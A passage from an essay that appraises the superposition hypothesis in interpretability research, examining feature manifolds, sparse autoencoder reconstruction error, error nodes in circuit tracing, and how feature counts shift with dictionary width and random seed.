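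T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* applies the same approach to openly available models. SAE features in these models also respond most strongly at particular line positions and less on either side, but automatically generated descriptions of the features often miss their role in counting.

Crowding can explain the twists. Suppose a network needs to represent each count as similar to its neighbours and unrelated to more distant counts. This is easy with 150 dimensions, but squeezing the same pattern into a few dimensions creates ripples, which make some distant counts slightly similar and others slightly opposed. Gurnee and colleagues found such ripples in the model and identified them with interference between features in superposition.

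Olah had anticipated part of this in his 2024 note. He suspected that manifolds might bend in more complicated ways than their basic shape required, because the model has to tell nearby points apart. He warned that what looks like noise outside a manifold's first few dimensions could be essential to its geometry. The counting curve, published fifteen months later, fits that suspicion well. However, he had worded it loosely, and he mentioned that his team had already seen hints of the effect in toy models.

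### Excluding, stretching and learning

In *Proofs and Refutations*, which Olah recommends in the same note, some pupils redefine "polyhedron" to exclude the hollow cube, and Lakatos calls this monster-barring. A superposition researcher would be monster-barring if they insisted, whatever the evidence, that every feature has one direction and that a circle must therefore be several features. Prieto and colleagues also describe the months as several features, but they are not monster-barring, because they predict when the circle should disappear.

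Another response is concept-stretching, or widening a term until it covers the awkward case. In Lakatos's book, this usually works against the theorem, as when widening "polyhedron" to include hollow cubes creates a counterexample. By contrast, widening "feature" protects the claim that activations are made of features. If any geometric structure can be a feature, as in the definition by Barez and colleagues, no shape can count against that claim.

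But the wider definition weakens the support for the hard core. If the days of the week are one circular feature instead of seven separate ones, they are no longer an example of crowding. The more such features a layer contains, the more the case for superposition depends on overlap between different manifolds.

The pupils who examine the proof instead find that it depends on removing one face of the polyhedron and stretching the rest flat, which is impossible with a hollow cube. They make this step an explicit condition of the theorem. Olah's note comes closest to this approach. It identifies one-dimensionality as the faulty assumption, keeps addition and scaling, and works out what these imply about the shape of a manifold.

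The note also stretches the idea of a one-dimensional feature somewhat, because a manifold can be redescribed as an infinite set of one-dimensional rays, and then it makes no difference whether a feature is called one-dimensional or multidimensional. Requiring multidimensional features to be continuous gives the distinction some meaning. By that standard, the character count is a better example of a multidimensional feature than the weekdays are.

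### The five appraisal questions

Both responses to the circles have made testable predictions. Allowing features to be manifolds has the more impressive support, which comes from a language model. However, ten overlapping one-dimensional features can trace the same curve, so this evidence does not clearly favour manifolds. The account based on correlations makes a more distinctive prediction, but the evidence for it comes from much simpler networks.

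| Question | Allowing features to be manifolds | Keeping one-dimensional features but letting them be correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Failed prediction and assumption | One latent per feature; the revision blames one-dimensionality | Features spread apart to limit interference; the revision blames the assumption that they occur independently |
| Revision, and whether available beforehand | Features can fill subspaces or lie on curves; only in outline, since the 2022 appendix never appeared | Correlated features can share a plane usefully; partly, since the 2022 paper considered correlated pairs |
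| New prediction | Small twists in a manifold help to separate nearby values; if the weekday circle is continuous, intermediate values fill its gaps | Circles follow patterns of co-occurrence and break up when the network has more room |
| Test and result | The counting curve supports the first; Gupta and colleagues found little support for the second | Prieto and colleagues confirmed both in small autoencoders, and left more complex models to future work |
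| Same prediction from a rival | Yes for the twists, which overlapping one-dimensional features also produce; no for the filled gaps | No for the break-up, since a circle that the network calculates with should remain |

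## Reconstruction error that larger dictionaries do not remove

An SAE never rebuilds activations exactly, and researchers informally call the missing part dark matter. They usually state it as a share of variance, where 0 means a perfect reconstruction and 1 means the SAE does no better than always guessing the average activation. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They reported that each explained at least 65 per cent of the variance, which leaves up to 35 per cent missing.

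The joint prediction fails only if the reconstruction error stops shrinking towards zero as dictionaries get wider. A large error alone is not an anomaly, because the dictionary may be too narrow.

### Features too rare to learn

In an Anthropic note of July 2024, Chris Olah argued that existing dictionaries were much too small. A recent SAE had found 13 million features, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah supposed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggested at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer. Claude could also identify Olah, though the team was far from finding a feature for him.

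If unlearned features make up the whole error, the error should follow a particular curve. Suppose an SAE learns features in order of the variance they contribute, and the i-th feature contributes an amount proportional to 1/i^(1+a). All the features beyond the first w then contribute an amount roughly proportional to

w^(−a)

This is a power law, and it approaches zero as w grows. If a is 0.3, making the dictionary ten times wider halves the error.

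Like Le Verrier's unseen planet, Olah's rare features fit the existing theory, and researchers can use the hypothesis to decide where to look. Templeton and colleagues found support for part of this hypothesis, a systematic relationship between how often a concept occurs and how large a dictionary must be to have a feature for it. But Olah also suspected that features below some level of rarity may be effectively impossible to find, and he compared SAEs to a telescope that shows only the brighter stars. If most features are too rare for any SAE that researchers can build, much of the hypothesis can't be tested.

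Olah used "dark matter" to mean these rare features. Later papers use the term for all reconstruction error, whatever its cause, so the name can make the rare-feature explanation look more established than it is.

### A power law plus a constant

A month before Olah's note, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, had reported a result that rare features do not easily explain. The team, at OpenAI, trained top-k SAEs on GPT-2 small and GPT-4, the largest with 16 million latents. They looked for scaling laws, formulas that relate the error to the dictionary's width or to the computing power used in training. A power law fitted much better when they added a constant:

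error = A·w^(−a) + e

The researchers had expected e to be zero. They suggested that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, with pure noise as the extreme case. To test how well SAEs reconstruct noise, they trained SAEs on random 768-dimensional Gaussian data. As the dictionary widened, the error fell with an exponent of only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 small. Halving the error would take a dictionary about 14 times wider at the GPT-2 rate, but about 34 million times wider at the Gaussian rate. Noise could therefore produce an error that looks constant, although the experiment does not show that GPT-2's activations contain noise.

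Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same pattern in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using published SAEs with about 60 active latents per token. Shi and colleagues give their fit for the unexplained share of variance:

0.186 + 2.708·w^(−0.317)

| Dictionary width | Part that shrinks | Constant | Total unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.186 | 0.311 |
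| 131,072 | 0.065 | 0.186 | 0.251 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.033 | 0.186 | 0.219 |

Making the dictionary 64 times wider removes less than a third of the reconstruction error. The constant part of the error makes up 60 per cent of the total at the smallest width and 85 per cent at the largest.

Not every SAE shows this pattern. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes SAEs trained on text embeddings, each a single list of numbers representing a scientific abstract. The SAEs' reconstruction errors followed power laws with no constant term and exponents between 0.12 and 0.18.

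### Why the constant is not a proved floor

The constant describes what would happen at infinite width, which nobody can observe. Other formulas can match the fit at the widths in the table and still approach zero. For example, an invented one without a constant is

0.372·w^(−0.04) + 12.8·w^(−0.555)

An alternative fit with a slowly shrinking term differs from the published fit by no more than 0.001 at any doubling of the width from 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents. That term has the exponent that Gao and colleagues measured for Gaussian noise. At a trillion latents, the alternative fit gives 0.12 and the published fit gives 0.19, but no one can train a dictionary that wide.

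An error floor above zero cannot hold at every width. As Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per token, because it could have a direction for every possible activation. Researchers would learn nothing about the network from such a dictionary. With one active latent per token, even explaining 90% of the variance in unstructured 768-dimensional data would take more than 10^380 latents. The useful question is whether the error levels off at widths that researchers can reach.

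Nor is the constant a property of the network alone. In the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4, it depends on k, the number of latents that the researcher allows to be active:

e = exp(−1.32 − 0.085·ln k)

This gives 0.20 for k = 32 and 0.18 for k = 128. Part of the apparent floor therefore comes from the limit on active latents.

Rare features could also produce a plateau. Suppose ten billion equally important features account for the 0.186 error. A dictionary that learned a million of them would remove only a ten-thousandth of that error, so the curve would look flat. This version of the hypothesis fits the data, but it no longer predicts that any feasible dictionary will reduce the error much.

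Two other explanations are less promising. One is training failure, since dead latents, which never activate, add nothing to the reconstruction. About 65 per cent of the latents in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary were dead. But only 7 per cent were dead in Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, and their fits of reconstruction error still needed a constant term.

The other possible cause is curvature. Shi and colleagues note that an SAE may need many latents to approximate a curved feature, but that curvature alone need not leave an error that persists as the dictionary grows. If N latents point evenly around a circle and one is active at a time, the unexplained share of the variance is about π²/(3N²). Ten latents leave about 3 per cent unexplained, and a hundred leave about 0.03 per cent.

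Shi and colleagues warn against attributing the constant to interference, which must occur when features outnumber dimensions. The known lower bound on interference applies to reading features' values with a linear decoder, whereas an SAE's encoder is nonlinear and its error is in reconstructing the activation. The bound also depends on how many features the network has, not on the dictionary's width. Superposition therefore does not predict the constant without further assumptions.

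### Predicting the missing part

Engels and colleagues investigated what the error contains by trying to predict it from the activation. They used about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, fitting linear predictors to 150,000 and testing them on the rest.

When an SAE does not represent certain directions at all, its error is the part of the activation that lies along them, and a linear map can recover that part exactly. The predictions of the error vector had an R² (the share of variance explained) between 0.15 and 0.72. R² was lower when dictionaries were wider or more latents were active.

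The tendency of SAEs to make every reconstruction slightly too small does not fully explain the predicted error. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10 per cent too short, but the predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation. If the shortening were the only cause, the two would point in the same direction and the similarity would be near 1.

The squared length of the error was easier to predict, with an R² between 0.70 and 0.95. Sparse features that the SAE had not learned would produce this result. Suppose the error consists of two features whose arrows, y₁ and y₂, are at right angles, and whose strengths are exactly 2 and 3 when active. The squared length of the error is 4 if only the first feature is active, 9 if only the second is, and 13 if both are. As long as the rest of the activation is at right angles to both arrows, measuring the activation along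 2y₁ + 3y₂ gives the same numbers. However, a single direction that tracked how difficult a passage is for the SAE could also give a high R², so this result is only weak evidence of unlearned features. Larger SAEs did tend to have large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

Engels and colleagues proposed that the error has three sources:

error = unlearned features + dense structure + error introduced by the SAE

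The researchers argued that the linearly predictable part of the error consists mostly of unlearned features and dense structure, and that the SAE itself introduces most of the rest. Dense structure here means anything that a few directions cannot capture, such as noise or nonlinear features, so it is a broader category than the dense latents discussed earlier.

In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries widened, while the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant. In other layers, the unpredictable part also fell somewhat. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the two parts were about equal at 16,384 latents. If the trends continue, the unexplained 0.311 in the table is made up of roughly 0.125 from features that wider dictionaries would learn, 0.03 of predictable error that would remain, and 0.155 of unpredictable error. On this account, the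 SAE causes most of the error that wider dictionaries would not remove.

Several tests bear on whether this division is real:

- **New SAEs trained on each part.** The one trained on the unpredictable part left 59 per cent of its variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the other. Its latents were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable. Both differences fit the proposal but are small.
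- **Artificial data.** The researchers treated an SAE's reconstructions as data with known features, then added noise to imitate either dense structure or introduced error. Their estimates closely tracked the amounts they had added, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90. The method failed on data built from random directions, so its success depends on the network's features being arranged much like SAE latents.
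- **A better encoder.** The researchers kept the dictionary's directions but chose the active latents with a slower, more thorough search. Total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 per cent, while the unpredictable part barely changed.

The third result makes the proposal harder to defend. If the SAE introduces the unpredictable error, its simple encoder is a likely source, but improving the encoder did not help. The error might instead come from the dictionary's directions or from the network itself. Shi and colleagues also caution that the division depends on what a linear map can predict, so the remainder need not be purely nonlinear or caused only by the SAE.

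### Unexplained variance and unexplained computation

The amount of variance an SAE misses can be a poor guide to how much the missing part matters to the network. Researchers often measure its importance by replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and checking how much worse the model predicts text.

When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their largest SAE's reconstructions, the result scored 98.2 per cent on a common scale, where 0 means replacing the activations with zeros and 100 means leaving them unchanged. But the model's predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computing power. Scores on the common scale tend to be high because replacing a layer's activations with zeros does enormous damage.

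Shi and colleagues review a 2026 experiment by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, which shows that a component can hold little variance and still strongly affect a model's output. Gurnee's team took directions in activation space that represent concepts and isolated a component that typically held 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. When they replaced this component with that of another concept, the new concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59 per cent of trials. Replacing everything except that component had this effect in only 5 per cent. Conversely, in a 2024 study by Dan Braun and colleagues, an SAE devoted 593 latents to a high-variance direction that had no measurable function after the first token.

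Engels and colleagues found that the predictable and unpredictable parts of the reconstruction error both harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the unpredictable part is not harmless noise, even if the SAE introduced it.

### Error nodes

Researchers who trace how features affect one another have to decide how to handle what the SAEs fail to reconstruct. Samuel Marks and colleagues included it in their diagrams of what they call sparse feature circuits. Each diagram has a node for every important latent, plus error nodes for what the SAEs miss. According to Shi and colleagues, removing the error nodes from the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output) severely disrupted the model.

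*what is the functional role of sae errors*, a preliminary report from the AI Safety Camp research programme, repeats this finding for Gemma 2 2B. The model had to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". The researchers also replaced error nodes with those from a sentence that called for the other verb form, which pushed the model towards that form. The nodes therefore seem to carry information about the particular sentence. The report also shows that averages can overstate how much of the model's performance a diagram explains. A diagram with about 1,000 nodes appeared to account for 83 per cent of performance on the task, but only 53 per cent once the researchers dropped sentences on which the model was unsure of the answer.

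In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used error nodes in a larger system. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on an 18-layer language model and used it in place of the model's neurons. This replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. Adding error nodes, which supply whatever is missing on a given prompt, makes it match the original exactly on that prompt.

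The team used two scores to measure how much of the explanation depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that does not come directly from error nodes. The replacement score is calculated by tracing influence all the way back from the output, and is the share that starts from the words of the prompt instead of from error nodes.

| Replacement model | Completeness score | Replacement score | Average path length |
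|---|---|---|---|
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 steps |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 steps |

The replacement score is lower because errors accumulate along a path. If 80 per cent of the influence remains after each step back, about 0.8^2.3, or 60 per cent, remains after 2.3 steps. With 78 per cent and 3.7 steps, about 40 per cent remains. Both results are close to the measured scores, so the cross-layer transcoder seems to do better mainly by shortening the paths rather than by leaving much less unexplained at each step. Its better score is therefore weak evidence that features spread across layers cause the reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the shorter paths may not match how the original model computes its answer.

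### Bookkeeping or protection

Error nodes could protect a favoured set of features from refutation. A dictionary of random directions would also match the network exactly if error nodes supplied the rest, so the exact match is no evidence that the features are right.

The size of the error nodes is informative, and Ameisen and colleagues report it even when it reflects badly on their method. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled capital letters. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace what had led to the refusal. The team also altered features and compared the effects in the replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Error nodes make the two models agree only on the unaltered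 prompt, so they do not guarantee agreement in this test.

Used this way, error nodes record an anomaly openly and measure its size, which fits Lakatos's view that scientists may list an anomaly and carry on working. They would instead shield the theory from the anomaly if researchers credited their features with the exact match that error nodes make possible, or published simplified diagrams without saying how much influence came from error nodes.

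However, no replacement score could refute the hard core, because a layer can be in superposition even if most of its activation is not made up of sparse features. A persistent error does threaten the stronger claim that sparse features account for nearly everything a layer represents, which is what makes superposition useful for explaining a whole network.

### The five appraisal questions

Rare features were a reasonable first explanation for the plateau, and researchers have kept finding more of them with wider dictionaries. But they explain the plateau only if most of them are too rare for any feasible dictionary to capture, and that added assumption is ad hoc₁ unless someone finds an indirect way to detect such features. The three-part division has led to more specific tests, with mixed results. Neither explanation gives much support to superposition in particular, because neither depends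 on features having overlapping directions.

| Question | Blaming unlearned rare features | Dividing the error into three parts |
|---|---|---|
| Failed prediction and assumption | The error shrinks towards zero; the revision keeps all five assumptions and blames the dictionary's width | The same prediction; the revision blames sparsity or linearity for the dense part, and the SAE for the introduced part |
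| Revision, and whether available beforehand | Many features are too rare for current dictionaries; yes, since researchers suspected in 2022 that their SAEs were too small | Activations contain dense structure, and SAEs add errors of their own; only partly, since researchers devised this division in response to the error |
| New prediction | Wider dictionaries find rarer features, and the error keeps falling towards zero | The linearly predictable part shrinks with width, while the rest stays constant and contains fewer learnable features |
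| Test and result | Templeton and colleagues confirmed the first; the fits by Gao and colleagues and by Engels and colleagues count against the second at feasible widths | Engels and colleagues confirmed the pattern in middle layers but found only small differences between the parts; a better encoder barely reduced the unpredictable part |
| Same prediction from a rival | Yes; rare features need not overlap, and error falls with width even for Gaussian noise | Yes; any theory that combines sparse features with something else predicts much the same |

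## Feature counts that depend on the dictionary

According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The number of dimensions is set by the network's design, but the number of features has to be estimated, and the estimates change with the width of the dictionary and even with the random values from which its training starts. There may be no definite number of features, which is why this anomaly bears most directly on the programme's hard core.

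### The hope of listing every feature

The count also matters because Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of features, partly to catch harmful behaviour that nobody had thought to test for. If each feature had its own neuron, a researcher could get the list by going through the neurons. Superposition makes the list much harder to get. Elhage and colleagues called any method that produces one a "solution to superposition".

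Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to deal with superposition. Researchers could train networks without it, search for the feature directions in an ordinary network after training, or reduce superposition during training to make the search easier. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) research mostly took the second approach. Elhage and colleagues guessed that this approach might need a dictionary a thousand or more times larger than the layer.

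The sizes of published dictionaries do not show how many features a model has. Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary for GPT-4 had 16 million latents, and Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, but both groups chose the sizes in advance. The number of latents that ever become active is a little more informative.

| Dictionary width | Share of dead latents | Live latents |
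|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The number of live latents keeps rising with the dictionary's width. It also depends on how dead latents are defined. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it stayed inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens, so a latent for something mentioned once in 100 million tokens would usually be counted as dead. They also found that the best width increases with the amount of computing power available, so a dictionary's size partly reflects its makers' budget.

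### Splitting, absorption and hedging

When a dictionary gets wider, several more specific latents often replace a single one. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. In one of their examples, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

Splitting changes the feature count but isn't necessarily misleading. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for tokens starting with a capital L and another for those starting with a lowercase l. Either this pair or a single "starts with L" latent could be the more useful description, depending on the purpose.

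They also found a more troublesome effect, which they named feature absorption. In a dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one latent seemed to mark tokens that start with S, but it stayed inactive on "short", where a latent for variants of that word was active instead. The second latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's was, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly the same amount of that direction.

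The team tested whether the model relied on this contribution by asking it for the first letter of "short". Switching off the "short" latent damaged the answer far more than switching off any other latent. After the team removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, switching off the latent no longer had a significant effect. Anyone using the main latent to detect words starting with S would therefore miss "short", even though the model handles it correctly. The team found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries.

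### Why training rewards absorption

Chanin and colleagues proved that, in a simple case, absorption lowers the training penalty. Let f₁ and f₂ be perpendicular unit vectors giving the directions for "starts with S" and "short", respectively. Both features have strength 1 when present, and "short" never occurs without "starts with S". Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The first latent has direction f₁, and the second has direction f₂ + δf₁.

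| Features present | First latent | Second latent | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ alone | 1 | 0 | f₁ |
| f₁ and f₂ | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁ = f₁ + f₂ |

The reconstruction is perfect whatever δ is. If both features are present with probability p₁₁ and f₁ alone with probability p₁₀, the expected sum of the latents' values is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

With p₁₁ = 0.2 and p₁₀ = 0.3, the expected sparsity loss falls from 0.7 without absorption to 0.5 with complete absorption, so training favours complete absorption.

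The proof has a gap because it lets the second latent's direction get longer as δ rises, whereas SAE training normally fixes the length of these directions. The conclusion still holds when the directions have length 1. The second latent's value then has to rise to √(1 + δ²), but the expected penalty still falls steadily, from 0.7 to about 0.58.

The same team trained SAEs with four latents each on artificial data containing four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could occur only together with another, the SAE showed feature absorption, and one latent represented a mixture of features. A correct feature count therefore would not have shown that each latent matched a single feature.

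Narrow dictionaries have a different problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that an SAE with fewer latents than there are features mixes correlated features, and that the mixing worsens as the dictionary narrows. Reconstruction error causes this mixing, not the sparsity penalty.

The two features above also illustrate this. Suppose the dictionary has room for only one latent. Pointing it along f₁ leaves an average squared error of 0.16. Tilting it 33 degrees towards f₂ cuts the error to 0.095, because f₂ is often present when f₁ is. If the two features occurred independently with the same frequencies, the best direction would be exactly f₁.

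Narrowing the dictionary encourages hedging and widening it encourages absorption, so adjusting the width is unlikely to remove both. A dictionary with the right number of latents can also score worse than a larger one. Suppose a layer has just two features, at right angles and always active, with independent strengths distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. Suppose also that a top-k SAE without an offset is allowed one active latent per input. Two latents along the true directions leave a quarter of the activations' squared length unexplained, while a thousand latents spread between those directions leave less than a millionth. Allowing two active latents would remove this advantage, but in a real network nobody knows how many features are active at once.

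### The search for canonical units

A list of features would be most useful if it were unique, complete and made up of indivisible parts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call units with all three properties canonical and test whether SAEs find them.

Stitching tests whether a dictionary is complete by inserting latents from a larger dictionary into it. A latent that improves the reconstruction carries information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that worsens it duplicates information already there. In GPT-2, latents whose direction had a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

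So smaller dictionaries are incomplete, as expected if there are many features. The result on indivisibility is more awkward because some latents in larger dictionaries resembled combinations of several latents in a smaller one, as if training had merged them to reduce the number of active latents. For example, a smaller dictionary might have separate latents for "blue" and "square", while a larger one has a single latent for blue squares that adds no new information.

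Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the directions of a first, which had 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four to rebuild each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the correct latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance.

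This is good evidence that many latents have meaningful parts, but weaker evidence that they are only combinations of those parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so much of what distinguishes Einstein may lie in the rest. Related features can also have overlapping directions without one being built from the other. If the network had a separate feature for Einstein that pointed partly towards "scientist", the meta-SAE's decomposition would still include "scientist". Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing the dictionary width that suits the task.

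### The same data, different latents

Like width, the seed, a number that sets the random values an SAE's training starts from, is an arbitrary choice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seeds and matched up their latents. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a similarity of at least 0.7 to those of the same latent in the other SAE. Only 42 per cent of latents were shared in a dictionary of 32,768 for the small model Pythia 160M, and 30 per cent in a dictionary of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B.

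With nine seeds for the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of each dictionary's latents still appeared in none of the other eight. Pooling the nine would therefore give more than 100,000 distinct latents, about three times as many as each dictionary contains. Many of the unshared latents could be described accurately in words, so a researcher with only one dictionary would have had no obvious reason to distrust them. Longer training increased the overlap between dictionaries, but widening them reduced it, whereas one would expect the overlap to grow if wider dictionaries were converging on a fixed list.

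Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results from a much larger experiment. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, they trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other SAEs had a latent with a similar decoder direction. About 52 per cent of latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the SAEs, while 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent.

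Removing a set of stable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The four-to-one ratio was meant to allow for the unstable latents' lower activity. Unstable latents more often responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. More training did not eliminate them, and their share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

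Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents in different runs occupy similar parts of the activation space. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run worked almost as well on another, and the main directions of variation among one run's unstable latents also described those of another run well. This suggests that SAEs from different runs cover the same region but divide it differently. However, by the team's measure, the region takes up about 60 per cent of the 768 dimensions, and even unrelated regions of that size would overlap a great deal.

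Their test on artificial data is cleaner. They created 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 with their own directions and 20 sharing a single plane. SAEs found the 80 in almost every run. They also found the plane, but a latent for the 20 features in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time, so the true count could not be recovered from the dictionaries. A single continuous two-dimensional feature in that plane could have produced much the same instability.

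### Controls with random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on activations they generated from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct target for activity. When all features were equally common, a top-k SAE found 99.9 per cent of them. Three other designs found almost none, even though they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the top-k SAE found 43 per cent and the others found 7 to 9 per cent, mostly the most common ones.

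The team then compared trained SAEs on language models with versions they had deliberately restricted. In one, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, each direction could move but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting value. In a third, the encoder stayed random.

The looser version came closest to normal SAEs. With one design, it explained 79 per cent of the variance, against 85 per cent for the normal SAE. With another, its written descriptions predicted activity almost as accurately. It also did as well or better in a test of whether editing latents could change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without disturbing others. Strictly frozen directions matched trained ones at picking out a named concept with a single latent, but they fell well behind on editing and on reconstruction, where they explained 58 per cent of the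 variance.

The looser version is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to one of the network's features, which is high in a space of thousands of dimensions. But two such dictionaries with different seeds would seldom agree. Even if two latents moved as far as allowed towards the same feature, their similarity to each other would be only about 0.36, well below the usual threshold of 0.7. Dictionaries can therefore score well on the standard tests while sharing hardly any latents. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of those tests, not as a verdict against SAEs.

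Agreement between seeds is a better check in this respect. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable latents mostly disappeared, although descriptions of the latents still scored well. Stability therefore depends on something the network learned in training. But it does not guarantee accuracy. Absorption lowers the training penalty whatever the seed, so SAEs could make the same mistake with every seed.

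### Blaming the instrument

The natural defence of superposition is that SAEs are bad at counting features, and the evidence for this is strong. Chanin and colleagues' artificial data had only four features in 50 dimensions, so there was no superposition, but the SAE still showed feature absorption. Korznikov and colleagues built superposition into their data, and most SAEs still missed most of the features. Since SAEs list features wrongly with or without superposition, a wrong or shifting list is weak evidence about whether a language model is in superposition.

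Prout's defenders made the same kind of argument about chlorine, but they were vindicated by the discovery of its isotopes, which did not rely on the purification they distrusted. The equivalent for superposition would be a way of counting features that does not use SAEs. Without one, a defender can blame the SAE for every inconsistent count, and the claim that there is a definite number becomes as safe from refutation as the superthread.

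The rival view is that there is no true number of features. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE's latents as useful divisions of the activation space, each of which can be divided further. On this view, wider dictionaries should keep producing new latents, and different seeds should divide the space differently. Both happen, but defenders of SAEs can also explain them through splitting, absorption and planes crowded with features, so these observations do not show which view is right.

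The hard core does not need a total, however, because a lower bound is enough. Gerasimov and colleagues found 52 per cent of latents stable, which is about 8,500 directions in a layer of 768 dimensions, or eleven per dimension. This is some of the better evidence for crowding in a language model, but a sceptic can fairly object that many of these latents may be stable combinations, like the latent for blue squares. To answer this, researchers would have to show that the network uses at least 769 of them separately.

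A lower bound on the number of features is not enough for the goal of listing every feature, because it cannot rule out a dangerous feature outside the list. Absorption also means that a feature on the list may be active where its latent is not. These problems seriously undermine the goal even if they come entirely from the dictionary method.

### Nested dictionaries and stable subspaces

Attributing an anomaly to the instrument is more convincing when it leads to a better instrument. The most prominent attempt to build one is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. It nests a small dictionary inside a larger one, often with several levels, and each level has to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents.

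The example of "starts with S" and "short" shows why this should help. Suppose the inner dictionary holds only the first latent. When both features are present, it now leaves an error of δf₁ + f₂, with a squared length of 1 + δ². Absorption adds p₁₁δ² to the reconstruction error and reduces the sparsity penalty by λp₁₁δ, where λ is the penalty's weight. If both levels' errors count equally, the best choice is δ = λ/2 instead of 1, so little absorption remains when λ is small.

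The drawback of this fix is that the inner dictionary has fewer latents than there are features, which is the condition for hedging. Its one latent would reconstruct the input better if it tilted towards "short". Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso therefore proposed a modified Matryoshka design.

In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) credit Matryoshka SAEs with partly addressing splitting and absorption. They also warn that the usual way of matching specific latents to general ones, by checking that the specific one is active only when the general one is, can pair unrelated concepts. In one of their dictionaries, this check paired a latent for expressions of time with one for "Republican" and "Democrat". Their design lets a latent be active only if its assigned parent is, and trains the two to reconstruct the activation together.

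If faulty training explains the unstable counts, better training should also make dictionaries agree more. Gerasimov and colleagues cite some support for this from a study by Sophie Wang and colleagues, in which a similar nested ordering made latents more consistent between seeds. In their own experiments, a related design trained at several levels of sparsity at once raised the stable share from 52 to 72 per cent, with slightly worse reconstruction. But Matryoshka SAEs were among the designs that found only 7 to 9 per cent of Korznikov and colleagues' features, which varied in how common they were. Those features occurred independently, so there was no hierarchy for the nesting to use, but a reliable method of counting features should work in that case too. The hardest test would be whether the latents stop changing as the dictionary widens.

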